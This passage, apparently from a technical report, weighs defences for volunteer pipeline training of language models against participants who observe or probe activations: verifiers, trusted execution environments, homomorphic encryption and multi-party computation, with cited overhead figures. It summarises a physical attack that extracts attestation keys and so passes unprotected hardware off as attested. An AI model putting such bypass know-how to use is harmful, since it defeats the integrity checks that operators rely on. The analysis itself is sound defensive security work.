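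Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour to run, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a graphics card. But the checks don't prevent passive observation, because a passive observer sends only correct activations.

They are also hard to combine with changing coordinates. A running average from before a change is useless afterwards unless the verifier knows the transform. A verifier that knows every transform and sees all the traffic is itself a two-sided observer. The verifier could instead compare each worker only with other replicas at the same moment, but in a test with outdated activations, only 23% of the workers flagged this way were malicious, compared with 100% when the verifier used a running average.

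### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an area of encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. If all the stages ran this way and encrypted their traffic, the owners of neighbouring machines could forward activations but not read them. This would stop both passive observation and probing. Protecting only the target stage would not help, because the observer reads that stage's inputs and outputs on other machines.

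The slowdown from using protected graphics cards has become moderate. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that training steps took about 11% to 13% longer on eight protected cards with their recommended settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. The slowdown came from encrypting the constant exchanges between cards that split individual layers. Passing activations from one pipeline stage to the next added almost no time. An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), found that steps took 8.7 times as long on average with four cards that each held the whole model.

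Protected cards can't exchange data with the network directly, so data sent between machines has to go through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine and did not measure this overhead. In their tests, the encrypted connection between processor and card carried about 10 gigabytes per second. That is much faster than a home internet connection, so the overhead might matter little in a volunteer network.

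*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also found that calculations on protected cards run at almost full speed and that moving data causes the delays. It identified a gap in the protection too, because attestation doesn't cover some of the components that route data between cards.

A more serious problem is that volunteers have physical access to their own machines. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel systems. These keys let them run software on a graphics card without any protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

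Intel and AMD don't count such physical attacks among the threats their hardware must resist, and Intel has said that a software update can't fix the encryption weakness. Some networks have responded by checking that machines are in secure data centres. The same check in pipeline training would exclude the home computers that most volunteers contribute.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, a user encrypts a prompt and the server processes it with unencrypted weights, which protects the prompt but not the weights. In a pipeline, however, each participant could use their own weights unencrypted and exchange only encrypted activations. Neighbouring participants would then learn nothing from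 the traffic unless the party with the decryption key worked with them.

Computing on encrypted data is far too slow for training. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed 128 encrypted tokens with Llama 3 8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 graphics card and 25.3 seconds on eight. At the eight-card speed, the forward pass alone for a single Pluralis-8B training step would take about 19 days.

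Secure multi-party computation is also an option. It uses random-looking shares, like the secure-inference protocols discussed earlier. As Fan and colleagues note, it requires a lot of communication and often assumes that the parties don't collude. Both are problems here, because the volunteers use home internet connections and the main threat is two colluding neighbours.
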